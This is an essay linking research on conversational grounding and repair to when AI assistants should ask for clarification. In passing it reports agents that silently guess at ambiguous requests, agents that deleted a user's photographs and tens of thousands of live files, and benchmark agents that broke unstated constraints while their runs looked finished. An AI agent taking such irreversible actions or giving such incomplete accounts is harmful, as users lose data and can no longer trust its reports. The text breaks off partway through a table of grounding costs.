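# Conversational grounding and repair as a model for when AI assistants should ask for clarification

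## Common ground and the assistant that guesses

Conversational grounding is the joint process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood one another well enough for what they are doing. Repair is the set of practices they use when speaking, hearing or understanding goes wrong. Sociologists developed the idea of repair in the 1970s by studying recordings of ordinary talk. Psychologists built on this work in the 1980s to develop the idea of grounding, using recorded conversations and laboratory tasks. Both ideas are also relevant to software that takes requests in everyday language, because its users rely on being understood too.

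Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to her company's files to "clean up the shared folder before Friday's audit." She may want the files sorted into subfolders or the old drafts deleted. The assistant can ask which she means. It can make a silent guess, such as deleting the drafts without mentioning that she might have meant sorting. Or it can act on a stated assumption, such as sorting the files, deleting nothing, and telling her that it took "clean up" to mean sorting.

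*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research for a user, divides responses in nearly the same way: the agent asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising that anything was unclear. That last category concerns whether the agent recognised the ambiguity, whereas a silent guess is any guess the assistant doesn't disclose. The user's drafts are deleted whether the assistant noticed both readings and said nothing or noticed only one.

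AI agents sometimes guess what a user means without saying so, with destructive results. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which examines whether agents hold back when they should, describes five failures involving verbs that have more than one practical meaning, such as "finalize". No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of the five. In two other cases, models took an ambiguous destructive verb literally and acted on it. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

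### Assistants, agents and preference training

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. An assistant is a language model that its developers have trained further to respond to requests. Part of this training is preference training, in which people, or other models used in their place, compare responses to the same request, and the developers adjust the model to produce the preferred kind more often. If the raters mark down replies that ask a question, the assistant will ask less, regardless of what the person who wrote the request would have wanted.

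In a chat, the assistant only produces text, so if it misreads the request about the folder, the user gets a list of files to delete, sees the mistake and says so. An agent is an assistant that can also act by running commands, editing files or sending messages, often taking many steps before the user looks again. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) says the difference is that a request to an agent ultimately corresponds to a sequence of concrete actions, and each interpretation may correspond to a different sequence.

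Two users' accounts show how much damage an agent's mistake can do. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* reports that the developer Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted fifteen years of her photographs, which he recovered from an older cloud backup. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that removed 48,218 live files in under two minutes, together with the stored history that could have restored them. Neither agent had misread the request. Davidov's agent ran a delete command on a folder that it wrongly treated as empty, and the other followed folder shortcuts into originals that its user had told it to leave alone. But a wrong guess about what "clean up" means could do similar damage, because the agent would use the same delete commands.

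### What it takes to share something

A colleague might have no trouble with the request about the folder, because of what she and the user already share. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants in a conversation take themselves to share, which requires more than having the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example. Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by emailing them separately or by sending one message addressed to both. Both men learn her plans either way, but only after the joint message can each rely on the other knowing them.

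David Lewis came to the idea in 1969 through problems of coordination. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, retell the puzzle he started from: two people must meet in New York, have arranged no place, and cannot communicate. Each should go where he expects the other to go, which depends on where the other expects him to go. If they keep meeting at the same spot, Lewis argued, this can become a convention, but only if both know that both will go there, and know that they expect it of each other. Stephen Schiffer, who in 1972 was analysing what it is for a speaker to mean something, wrote the condition out as a list. A and B mutually know that *p* if:

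- A knows that *p*, and B knows that *p*;
- A knows that B knows that *p*, and B knows that A knows that *p*;
- A knows that B knows that A knows that *p*, and the same for B, and so on without end.

Knowledge is too strict a requirement for most conversation, since people often rely on propositions that are false or that they only suppose. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) therefore bases his definition on acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some reason, whether or not one believes it. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. The user and her colleague can plan on the assumption that the auditors will look only at last year's files, even if neither is sure of it.

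But nobody can inspect common ground from outside. Each participant acts on their own beliefs about it, and those beliefs can differ. Stalnaker calls a context "defective" when the parties presuppose different things, and notes that the defect may go unnoticed. In the chapter *Common ground* of his book *Using Language*, Clark (1996) imagines asking his son what he thought of "the snail shell" and getting the answer "What snail shell?", because the son had taken it for a conch. In the folder case, the user presupposes sorting but the assistant assumes deletion, and nothing reveals the mismatch until she opens the folder.

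### The regress, and a way out of it

Clark and Marshall tested how much of Schiffer's endless list a speaker needs. In their example, Ann and Bob read together in the morning paper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy that night. Ann then sees a correction in the late edition, which gives the film as *Monkey Business*. She later asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", meaning *Monkey Business*. If Bob hasn't seen the correction, he will think of the wrong film, so Ann has to know that he knows what is showing. But even if she finds that he has circled the correction, he may not know that she has seen it. He will then probably still take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, because as far as he can tell she is going by the morning paper. Clark and Marshall add another layer of knowledge, construct another story in which it isn't enough, and show that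 this process never ends.

This produces a paradox. If Ann had to check every layer and each check took some time, she could never finish. Yet people say phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in a few seconds.

Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally check the first few layers and stop, though they allow that this may happen sometimes. Layered statements are very hard to follow. In one study they cite, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could handle even "A knows that B knows", yet children of six to eight already seem to refer to things successfully much of the time. They concede that the studies of children are far from decisive. Their stronger argument is that people don't need to check the layers one by one. The best reason Ann could have for believing the third layer is that she and Bob looked at the correction together, and that fact supports every other layer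 as well.

Their model case, which they adapt from Schiffer, has Ann and Bob at a table with a candle between them, each seeing the other look at it. Ann knows that there is a candle. Assuming that Bob is paying attention, he knows it too, so she knows that he knows. Assuming that he reasons as she does, he has reached the matching conclusion about her, and she can work that out as well. The steps could go on for ever, but she does not have to take them. Following Lewis, Clark and Marshall reduce the requirement to a basis, some state of affairs *G* that meets three conditions:

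1. Both people have reason to believe that *G* holds.
2. *G* indicates to both that each has reason to believe that *G* holds.
3. *G* indicates to both that *p*.

Clark quotes Lewis's warning that the endless list is "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

Philosophers still disagree about what the list describes. Schiffer defended it as implicit knowledge, like an Oxford don's knowledge that his grandmother never married Mussolini, which he has without ever having considered the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the comparison because nobody would readily affirm the seventy-sixth layer of "I know that you know". It reads Lewis as describing reasons to believe, which two people can have without limit while forming only the first few of the beliefs those reasons support. On that reading, too, the list depends on whether the parties have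 a good basis for it.

### Which bases an assistant has

It is debatable whether a program can share common ground with a person. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) questions whether mutual knowledge and mutual belief are sensible aims between people and language models, because a model can show signs of grounding, such as repeating the user's words, without any shared plan or goal. Stalnaker's notion of acceptance helps somewhat, because an agent that deletes drafts is treating one reading of its instructions as true, whether or not it has beliefs. But his definition of common ground also requires beliefs about the other party. An easier question to answer is what evidence each side has about what the other takes for granted, and Clark and Marshall's classification is useful here. They find that people infer mutual knowledge from being present together,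 earlier conversation, membership of the same community, and combinations of these.

Being present together is the strongest basis for common ground, because the extra assumptions it needs are ones people can usually take for granted: that both parties are attending, at the same time, and are rational. A colleague standing at the user's desk, looking with her at forty files called "draft_old", would have good evidence about which mess she meant. An assistant can list the same files, perhaps more thoroughly, but it usually cannot tell what she is looking at, and she may not know which files it has opened. It has the information, but much less of that information is mutually known. An interface that showed both of them the same open folder would close only part of this gap.

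An assistant's clearest basis for common ground is the earlier conversation. Once Ann has said "I bought a candle yesterday", she can speak of "the candle", provided that Bob understood her and remembers. Within one conversation, the model normally receives the previous messages as part of its input. If the user wrote ten minutes ago that last year's auditors complained about missing drafts, the assistant has a strong reason not to delete any. But saying something does not automatically make it common ground. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) use the example of Ann telling Bob "She's leaving". Bob may mishear this as "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane when she means Connie, or think the woman is leaving her husband when Ann means her job. Ann and Bob have to establish that he understood her well enough for current purposes, which is the grounding criterion.

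This basis weakens across conversations. Some assistants keep a compressed record of past sessions and retrieve parts of it later. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether grounding survives this compression and retrieval. One obvious failure would be a note that reads "user dislikes clutter", which could be true and still omit that she and the assistant had agreed never to delete anything from the shared folder.

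People can also base common ground on membership in the same community. Two people who know that they are both educated Americans can each assume that the other knows who the first president was. This requires that both belong to the community, that both know that they do, and that everyone in it knows the fact. Clark distinguishes inside information, which members have and assume other members have, from outside information, which is an outsider's idea of the kinds of things members know. For example, he can assume that a New Zealander knows the price of petrol there without knowing it himself. His examples of what fellow employees share include company practices.

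An assistant's training text covers audits in general and the fact that firms have rules on keeping records. The assistant doesn't have the rule for the user's firm unless somebody has put it in the assistant's instructions or in a file it can read. A colleague of five years might know that in that office, "clean up before the audit" means moving drafts to the archive and deleting nothing.

The user may also misjudge what information the assistant has. Clark reports experiments by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which Columbia students estimated how many fellow students could identify various public figures. The estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with actual identification. Yet students who could name General Alexander Haig from his picture gave much higher estimates for him than students who could not. Someone who has followed the office rule for years seems likely to make the same mistake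 about an assistant.

Having the relevant information is different from working out that the other party has it too. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), researchers gave pairs of models the same set of stories to draw on in a communication game. Stronger models exploited the stories when told that the other player knew them. When they weren't told, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 showed little sign of inferring it. This is weak evidence about how a current assistant treats a user, because the game was between models and both models were released in 2025.

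### Three ways for a request to be unclear

Thin common ground can make requests unclear in different ways. An ambiguous expression, such as "clean up", has more than one meaning that fits. A missing detail is something the assistant needs for the job but the request doesn't specify, such as how old a draft must be in "delete the old drafts". An unstated goal is a purpose the user hasn't mentioned. "Sort the files by client" contains no ambiguous word and may lack no detail, but it is the wrong job if the user wants the auditors to find things quickly and the auditors work by date.

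Researchers define ambiguity and underspecification inconsistently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) contrasts ambiguity, where it is unclear which problem the user is posing, with underspecification, where the problem is clear but the information needed to solve it is missing. *LHAW* (2026), on long agent tasks, makes a similar distinction. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts both as underspecification. *Safeguarding LLM Agents* treats ambiguity as a property of language and underspecification as dependent on context, so a request can be insufficient in one setting and adequate in another. For example, "clean up" in the folder request can mean archive or delete, but the request is adequate in an office where everybody archives and nobody deletes.

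The distinctions matter because some gaps are easier to notice than others. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that ambiguity tends to be easy to notice because the competing readings are there in the request, whereas nothing in the request shows that a detail is missing, and a model can silently fill in a value. That is plausible for a careful reader, but no model mentioned the competing readings in the *AgentAbstain* cases, although they were there too. Some gaps also don't need a question. *LHAW* runs agents on incomplete tasks to find out which omissions cause consistent failure, which lead to differing results and which are benign. Not specifying whether to name the archive subfolder "Old" or "Archive" is probably benign.

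*AM-Bench* (2026) divides requests differently, into goal, context and constraint, and makes each either ambiguous or missing. When the goal was unclear, agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full request, partly because some stopped to ask. When the context was unclear, they processed about 66,600 more tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) without succeeding more often. When a constraint was missing, they completed slightly more tasks than with the full request, but every completed run broke the constraint. The violations are unsurprising because nobody gave the agents the rule, but the owner of the shared folder should worry that the runs looked finished. If the firm must keep its drafts for seven years and the request omits this, an agent can delete them all and report the job done.

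Where the assistant should look also depends on the kind of gap. An earlier message may show what "clean up" means, and the dates on the files may suggest which drafts are old. The assistant is less likely to learn from any file why the user wants the folder clean by Friday, and she may be the only one who can tell it.

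## The grounding criterion: when something counts as understood

When two people share little, the speaker needs some way to find out whether the listener has understood her. Clark and Schaefer argued that people require more than a lack of objection before they treat something as understood. Many theories of conversation had assumed that what a speaker says joins the common ground automatically, or unless the listener objects. Clark and Schaefer drew their evidence from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of British conversations that researchers had secretly taped in and around universities.

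### What it takes to ask a question

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses an exchange from the same corpus. Alan says to Barbara, with a couple of stumbles, "do you and your husband have a car". She says "have a car?", he says "Yeah", and she says "No", meaning that they don't have one. Alan's first turn was an interrogative sentence, but he hadn't yet managed to ask Barbara anything, because she wasn't sure how the sentence ended.

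Clark and Schaefer call what Alan eventually achieves a contribution, and they divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan says something to Barbara, assuming that if she responds with strong enough evidence, he can believe she understands what he means. In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives evidence that she believes she understands, assuming that once Alan notices it, he will also believe she understands. Alan's question is the presentation. The acceptance includes "have a car?" and "Yeah", and it is complete only when Barbara begins her answer and Alan lets the answer stand. Alan also has to understand "have a car?", so that question is a smaller contribution within the larger one.

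When Alan finishes speaking, Barbara may believe that she is in any of four states, for the whole utterance or for part of it:

- State 0: she didn't notice that he said anything.
- State 1: she noticed that he said something but didn't hear it correctly.
- State 2: she heard it correctly but didn't understand what he meant.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

Barbara seems to think she is in state 3 for "do you and your husband" and in state 2 for the rest, which is why she queries only "have a car". An assistant that works from typed text should have little trouble noticing or hearing. It receives "clean up the shared folder" exactly as the user typed it, and most of the possible errors are in interpreting what she meant. But the states describe what the listener believes about her own understanding. A listener who has misunderstood without realising it believes she is in state 3,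 so she has no reason to ask.

### Enough for current purposes

Because people never understand each other perfectly, Clark and Schaefer set a lower standard, the grounding criterion. An utterance meets it when the speaker and the listener mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". If the listener understands but the speaker can't tell, they haven't met the criterion. How well the listener needs to understand depends on what the two of them are doing.

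In one of the London-Lund conversations, a speaker describes a wedding at which the guests had a huge tea in an orchard at Grantchester. The listener occasionally says "yes" and laughs. It hardly matters if he pictures the wrong orchard, but one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. In the calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Schaefer studied, callers repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time. In another telephone call, one speaker gives his address as "forty-nine Skipton Place", the other repeats "Forty-one", and the first corrects him. If the second speaker had only said "uh huh", neither would have noticed the mistake.

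People also change how much they say before they check that they've been understood. In the longer turns of the London-Lund conversations, listeners said "yes" or "m" after a median of nine words. Someone dictating an address stops after every few words so the other person can confirm each piece. Clark and Schaefer say this is because checking every word would take too long, while checking too rarely would let misunderstandings pile up.

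The two parties don't always apply the same standard. Clark and Brennan imagine a father teaching his five-year-old son to work a machine. The son may think he has understood an instruction while the father still has serious doubts and goes on testing him. Something similar could happen with the shared folder if the user knows that her firm must keep its drafts for seven years and nobody has told the agent. Her standard would then be stricter than the agent's, and the agent couldn't tell that from her request.

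The criterion covers only understanding. *Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that meeting it doesn't make what comes next correct. An assistant could interpret "sort the files by client" exactly as the user meant and still put a third of the files under the wrong client.

### What listeners offer as evidence

Clark and Schaefer list five main types of evidence that a listener can give, which they rank roughly from weakest to strongest.

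| Type of evidence | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Goes on attending as before | Barbara keeps looking at Alan while he talks |
| Relevant next turn | Starts on something that fits what the speaker said | She answers his question |
| Acknowledgement | Nods or says "uh huh" | The "yes" during the wedding story |
| Demonstration | Shows what she took the speaker to mean | She paraphrases him |
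| Display | Repeats some or all of his words | The caller reads the number back |

The relevant next turn can carry a lot of information despite its low rank. In one example, a speaker asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, and the listener says about a hundred miles. By not asking for a repeat, she indicates that she thinks she understood. Her answer shows that she recognised a question, and because it is a distance, it also shows part of what she took the question to be. If the speaker had been asking how long the drive takes, he would now know that she had misunderstood.

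In another conversation, one speaker asks "who evaluates the property", and the other says that it is the surveyor for the building society. The first speaker replies "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". Neither had noticed a misunderstanding until the answer revealed it. So people can tell only in retrospect whether a question was understood, because the person who asked can still reject the answer.

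Without evidence of this kind, the speaker would have to rely on the absence of complaints. Clark and Brennan object that people would then often accept things as understood with little justification, because listeners also don't complain when they aren't paying attention or when they mishear a word as another plausible one. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, a speaker is describing a boy in his class when the listener asks "what's his name then Charlie". The speaker carries on about his other pupils, without objecting to the question or giving any sign that he has taken it in. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener did not succeed in asking it.

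A speaker can observe a listener's continued attention even when the listener is silent. Clark and Brennan cite Charles Goodwin's finding that speakers will begin a sentence, wait for a listener who isn't looking at them to start turning towards them, and begin again. An assistant has no such evidence from a user who has closed the chat window.

Requiring positive evidence seems to lead to a regress. If Barbara says "uh huh" to show that she understood Alan, he has to show that he understood her "uh huh", and she then has to accept his reply. Clark and Schaefer's solution is that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. In one conversation, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". The repetition is a display, the "yes" is only an acknowledgement,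 and the thanks is the next thing to say. The thanks accepts the "yes" without a separate turn, so the chain stops. Continued attention can also end the chain, but Clark and Schaefer could only assume that it did, because their transcripts didn't record where people were looking.

### Traum's objections

David Traum built dialogue systems, which have to decide what to do during a conversation. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, Traum (1999) objects that Clark and Schaefer's two phases are often clear only afterwards. In his example, from planning rail freight, one speaker says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges", and the other says "ok". On Clark and Schaefer's account, the two instructions form a single presentation. If the other speaker had said "ok" after "Corning", the first instruction would have been a complete presentation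 by itself. A system that has heard only the first instruction can't tell whether it is a complete presentation or part of a longer one.

He also doubts the grades of evidence. He thinks a demonstration usually proves more than a display, because someone can repeat words without understanding them. The MapTask dialogues, in which one person describes a route to another and neither can see the other's slightly different map, support him. In one dialogue, the direction giver mentions a meadow, the follower asks "a vast meadow?", and the giver confirms it. But one map has two vast meadows and the other has only one, and the two people are thinking of different meadows. Repeating the name can't reveal this. When the follower says what the meadow is next to, they settle on the same one, but it isn't the one the giver first meant, and the confusion comes back later.

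In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) measured how often this happens by having GPT-5 label about 13,000 references in these dialogues. Listeners took 1.8% of all references to mean a different landmark from the one intended. The rate was 12% for landmarks that appeared twice on one map and once on the other, but only 0.2% for landmarks that were identical on both maps. The overall rate is uncertain, because one of the researchers checked three dialogues by hand and found at least one labelling error in 5.6% of the references. GPT-5 also missed a misunderstanding that lasted for nearly half of one conversation, even though it had both maps. But labelling errors seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 12% and 0.2%.

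Traum's most damaging objection is that the next turn may not show whether the previous one was heard. If Barbara says "uh huh" and Alan goes on with his story, he may have accepted her "uh huh" or he may not have heard it. Traum proposes asking whether Alan's next remark would have made equal sense if Barbara had said nothing. If so, it is weak evidence that he heard her. A short answer such as "only Friday and Monday" is strong evidence that the speaker heard a question, because it would make no sense without one.

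### Grounding acts, and what later models kept

Earlier in the 1990s, Traum and colleagues had worked out an alternative that replaces the two phases with seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. A system can assign these acts to each utterance as it arrives, and each act changes the status of the unit of information under discussion. In the car exchange, Alan's question initiates a unit that needs an acknowledgement. Barbara's "have a car?" requests a repair, so the unit now needs a repair from Alan. His "Yeah" supplies it, and her "No" acknowledges the question and grounds it. After every turn, the system has a record of what is still outstanding. The status "grounded" is a current best guess, which a later repair can overturn.

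Traum himself describes limitations of this approach. His model recognises only two levels, grounded and ungrounded, which he calls an oversimplification. It can also be hard to tell which act someone has performed. Barbara's "have a car?" and the listener's "F six two" are both repetitions, but she is asking for help and he is confirming the number. The model also fits speech better than other media. In a set of spoken planning dialogues, over 93% of substantive turns received a response that helped ground them, compared with 41% of messages when people solved a mystery together in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard.

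Traum therefore sketches a way to work out whether a grounding act is worth performing. Its value rises with how much it matters that the other person understands, including how far the task would suffer if they didn't, and with how much the act would add to what is already established. Its value falls with the effort it takes, including any repairs it sets off. A system could use these factors to judge whether understanding is "sufficient for current purposes", although Traum offers no way to measure them.

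Later computational work kept the grounding acts and reintroduced degrees of grounding. Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Grounding*, had two annotators label 430 typed conversations and 50 spoken ones. They counted information as highly grounded if the listener repeated it back, moderately grounded if the listener acknowledged or used it, and weakly grounded if the listener moved on to something else. Moving on didn't count after a question or an instruction that called for action. Because people sometimes typed at the same time, a message wasn't treated as evidence of understanding if it appeared too soon for its writer to have read the previous one and replied.

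The results support some of Traum's worries. Annotators of the spoken conversations needed later utterances to label 171 of the 4,934 utterances correctly, so assigning acts turn by turn doesn't entirely solve the problem of hindsight. The type of evidence also varied between spoken and typed conversations. Explicit acknowledgements made up about 21% of the labelled acts in the spoken conversations and 7% in the typed ones, while moving on made up 2% and 17%. The tasks differed too, so typing may not fully explain the difference, but people who type to an assistant may well also give it mostly weak evidence.

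Work on assistants has also kept the basic requirement of positive evidence. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* applies it to agents that act on records of earlier sessions.

### An assistant's output as a next turn

One could argue that assistants meet this requirement all the time, because they nearly always respond. Clark and Schaefer count doing what someone asked as a relevant next turn, and in their example one person asks for the horseradish and the other passes it. On this view, an assistant that drafts a letter or sorts a folder has given evidence of how it understood the request, and the user can object if it misunderstood her. Whether the assistant understands anything as a person does doesn't matter much here, because the user relies on what she can work out from the output. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), which draws on Clark and Schaefer,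 argues that at least some of the operations that make up a conversation really take place between a person and such a program.

Sometimes she can work out a lot. Suppose she asks for a note to her team about cleaning up the shared folder, which could mean either telling them it has been done or asking them to do it. If the assistant writes three lines beginning "Please archive your old drafts by Thursday", she can see that it chose the second reading. If she meant the first, she can say so before anyone receives the note, and she has lost only a few seconds. This closely resembles the exchange about who evaluates the property.

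But this works only because the note would have looked different under the other reading. Suppose instead that she asks how many drafts are in the folder, and the assistant answers "312". The answer shows that the assistant recognised a question about quantity, but she can't tell whether it counted the drafts in subfolders, since either count would be plausible. Traum's test is whether a reply would make sense if the earlier remark had never occurred. For an ambiguous request, the more useful test is whether the user would have noticed a difference if the assistant had chosen the other reading.

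A long report can fail that test even when the difference is on the page. If she asks how spending on contractors changed last year, the assistant may use the calendar year when she meant the financial year. The totals and charts would differ, but she has no other version to compare them with, and the dates may appear only in a note on page fourteen. She also has to judge whether the figures are right. *Is That Clear?* cites research that treats the difficulty of verifying outputs as a separate barrier from failures of common ground, and here she faces both. People in conversation avoid much of this by stopping every few words for a "yes". She sees a thirty-page report only after the assistant has based all of it on one interpretation of her request. Putting "January to December" in the title would help more than making the report shorter.

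The missing drafts make it clear how the agent understood "clean up", but too late. The user sees that they are gone only when she opens the folder, which may be on the morning of the audit. In Clark and Schaefer's account, the original speaker can veto any reply that shows a misunderstanding. When the speaker in the property example did this, both speakers dropped the answer about the surveyor and went on as if it had never come up. The user can reject the deletion, but that won't bring the drafts back unless there is a backup.

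The message that comes with the work may be all she sees at the time. "I've cleaned up the shared folder ahead of Friday's audit" repeats her words, which puts it at the top of Clark and Schaefer's scale. But it would be true on either reading, so it is no better as evidence than the repeated "vast meadow". "I moved 40 old drafts to the archive and deleted nothing" is a demonstration, and it gives her the information she needs. If the agent deleted the drafts instead, an equally specific message at least lets her look for a backup straight away. But an agent that doesn't know about the seven-year rule has no reason to mention breaking it.

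The user's next message is also evidence, but an assistant can easily read too much into it. Suppose she replies, "Thanks, now book a room for the auditors." In the contribution model, she seems to have accepted the agent's reading of "clean up" because she moved on without objecting. But she would need a room whatever had happened to the drafts, and she may not have opened the folder yet. By Traum's test, her reply is at best weak evidence that she knows what the agent did, and a poor reason to delete the drafts in the next folder too.

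## Least collaborative effort: how speakers and listeners share the work

The user could have saved her drafts by writing a fuller request, such as "move drafts older than a year to the archive and delete nothing", and on a traditional view of language she should have. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1967 that people in conversation cooperate and follow several maxims. Under the maxim of Quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Under the maxim of Manner, she should, among other things, be brief. Clark and Brennan treat these maxims as a form of the principle of least effort, under which speakers should do no more work than it takes for listeners to understand them easily. A speaker who follows this principle produces what they call a proper utterance, one that she believes her listener will understand readily and fully.

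Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this a literary model in *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986) because it treats a speaker as if she were writing for a distant reader. In one of their examples, a man says "That tree has, uh, uh", his listener says "tentworms", and he says "Yeah". He never produced a proper utterance, but together they finished the sentence faster than he would have alone.

They therefore propose the principle of least collaborative effort. Speakers and listeners try to minimise their combined work, from the moment one starts a contribution until both accept it. More care over the first attempt usually means less fixing afterwards, and people look for the combination that takes the least work overall. This can mean a poor first attempt, if the listener can correct it with one word.

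This criticism may not fit Grice well. Davies (2006), in *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, argues that linguists often misread Grice as asking speakers to be as helpful as possible. Grice's theory explains how listeners make sense of remarks that would otherwise seem pointless, and those remarks give the listener extra work. So Grice could accept the user's five-word request. Clark and his colleagues refute the narrower view that a speaker has to get the wording right alone.

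### Why first attempts fall short

Clark and Brennan give three reasons why speakers don't produce proper utterances.

The first is time pressure. Speakers give themselves limited time to plan, so they start with an inadequate phrase and then fix it. One speaker says "Number 7's the goofy guy that's falling over" and then adds "with his leg kicked up". Another uses "what's his name" as a placeholder until he remembers the name Micky Cohn.

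Speakers also make errors. Alan could have avoided stumbling over "car" by taking longer over his question to Barbara.

The last reason is ignorance. Even with more time, a speaker may not know enough about the listener to choose the right words. One man trying to identify an abstract figure says "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone, to ask whether the description will do. If it won't, the listener can offer a better one. Similarly, a user may not know which of her words an assistant will find unclear.

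Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs list complexity where Clark and Brennan list error. Some descriptions are too long for listeners to take in at once, so speakers give them in pieces and wait for an "okay" after each.

### Twelve figures and six trials

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account with a matching game that Robert Krauss and colleagues had devised in the 1960s. Two Stanford students sat on either side of a screen with identical sets of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made from seven simple shapes, and many of the figures looked vaguely like people. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order, and both could talk as much as they liked. They played six times, with the cards in a new order each time. Eight pairs took part, and each pair needed about 25 minutes for the six trials.

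Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, with most of the drop coming between the first and second trials. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures, so they got faster without making many mistakes.

One director described the same figure like this:

| Trial | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
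| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 and 5 | "the ice skater", after giving its place in the order |
| 6 | "The ice skater", and nothing else |

This director was unusual in needing only one turn each time. Matchers usually had more to do at first. On trial 1, they asked for more description on 36% of placements, and on 37% they added a detail of their own and asked the director to confirm it. By trial 6, these figures had fallen to 3% and 2%. The simplest exchange, in which the director names a figure and the matcher just says "okay", rose from 18% of placements to 84%.

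### What the shortening shows

The students knew they had the same cards, but they had no agreed way of seeing them. In a pilot study with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away. With the tangrams, no director began with a phrase like "the ice skater". On trial 1, directors always described the figure first, usually by saying what it looked like, and only later referred to it as something both partners would recognise.

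Either partner could supply the description they settled on. One director struggled to describe a figure, saying it seemed to be carrying something or perhaps looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether it was "the guy that's pointing to the left again", and the director agreed. On the next trial, the director called it "the guy pointing to the left". Using the same game, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) recorded a director describing a figure as someone who seemed to be climbing stairs. The matcher pointed out a slanted diamond on the right side, and the director confirmed it and said where it seemed to be attached.

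Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue against practice alone as an explanation for some of the shortening, partly because of how word counts changed within each trial. Directors used fewer words as they worked through the twelve cards, as any theory would predict, since there were fewer figures left to confuse. But the number of words fell by 4.6 per card on trial 1 and by only 0.4 per card on trial 6, although the choice narrowed in the same way. They conclude that by then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already agreed on. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a director using only eight words has little left to cut.

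Earlier experiments by Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer are more convincing. People who repeatedly referred to the same figure shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return, and people who talked into a tape recorder shortened theirs less. Those using the recorder got just as much practice, but they had no partner to accept "the ice skater" and so make it safe to use again.

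"Clean up the shared folder" is about as brief as a description from trial 6. It might work just as well if the user said it to a colleague after they had prepared for five audits together. But when a user first types it to an assistant, the two have no earlier exchanges to rely on, as on trial 1.

### What the medium changes

How people divide the work also depends on the medium they use. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort face to face, but sending it can interrupt someone who is typing. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have.

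| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both people are in the same surroundings | Two colleagues at one desk can look at the same open folder |
| Visibility | They can see each other | On a video call, each can see the other frown |
| Audibility | They can hear each other | On the telephone, a rising tone turns "the ice skater?" into a question |
| Cotemporality | One receives the message at about the time the other produces it | A telephone listener hears each word as it comes, but a letter arrives days later |
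| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | A listener smiles while the speaker is still talking |
| Sequentiality | Their turns can't get out of order | Across a table an answer follows its question, but in an inbox ten other messages may come between them |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back to the message | She can reread an email, but speech fades |
| Revisability | The sender can change the message privately first | A letter writer can redo a sentence that nobody has seen |

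Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties. The telephone lacks copresence and visibility, and letters and email have only the last two properties. Typed chat with an assistant shares some properties with letters and some with conversation. The user can revise her message before sending it and reread the reply, and the turns stay in order, but the assistant can't signal that it understands while she is still typing.

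When a medium lacks one of these properties, some ways of grounding take more effort. Clark and Brennan describe eleven costs of grounding. The speaker bears the first two, the listener bears the next two, and they share the rest.

| Cost | What takes the effort | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning what to say | Describing a tangram is harder than naming a zebra |
| Production | Getting the words out | Most people speak faster than they type |
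| Reception | Listening, reading or waiting | A reader watches a slow typist's message appear letter by letter, corrections included |
| Understanding | Working out the meaning | An email says "yes, do that", and the reader has to remember what it answers |
| Start-up | Opening the exchange | Across a desk, a name is enough, but an email needs an address and a recipient who checks her inbox |
| Delay | Pausing to plan | A long silence on the telephone sounds as if the speaker has gone, but nobody notices it in a letter |
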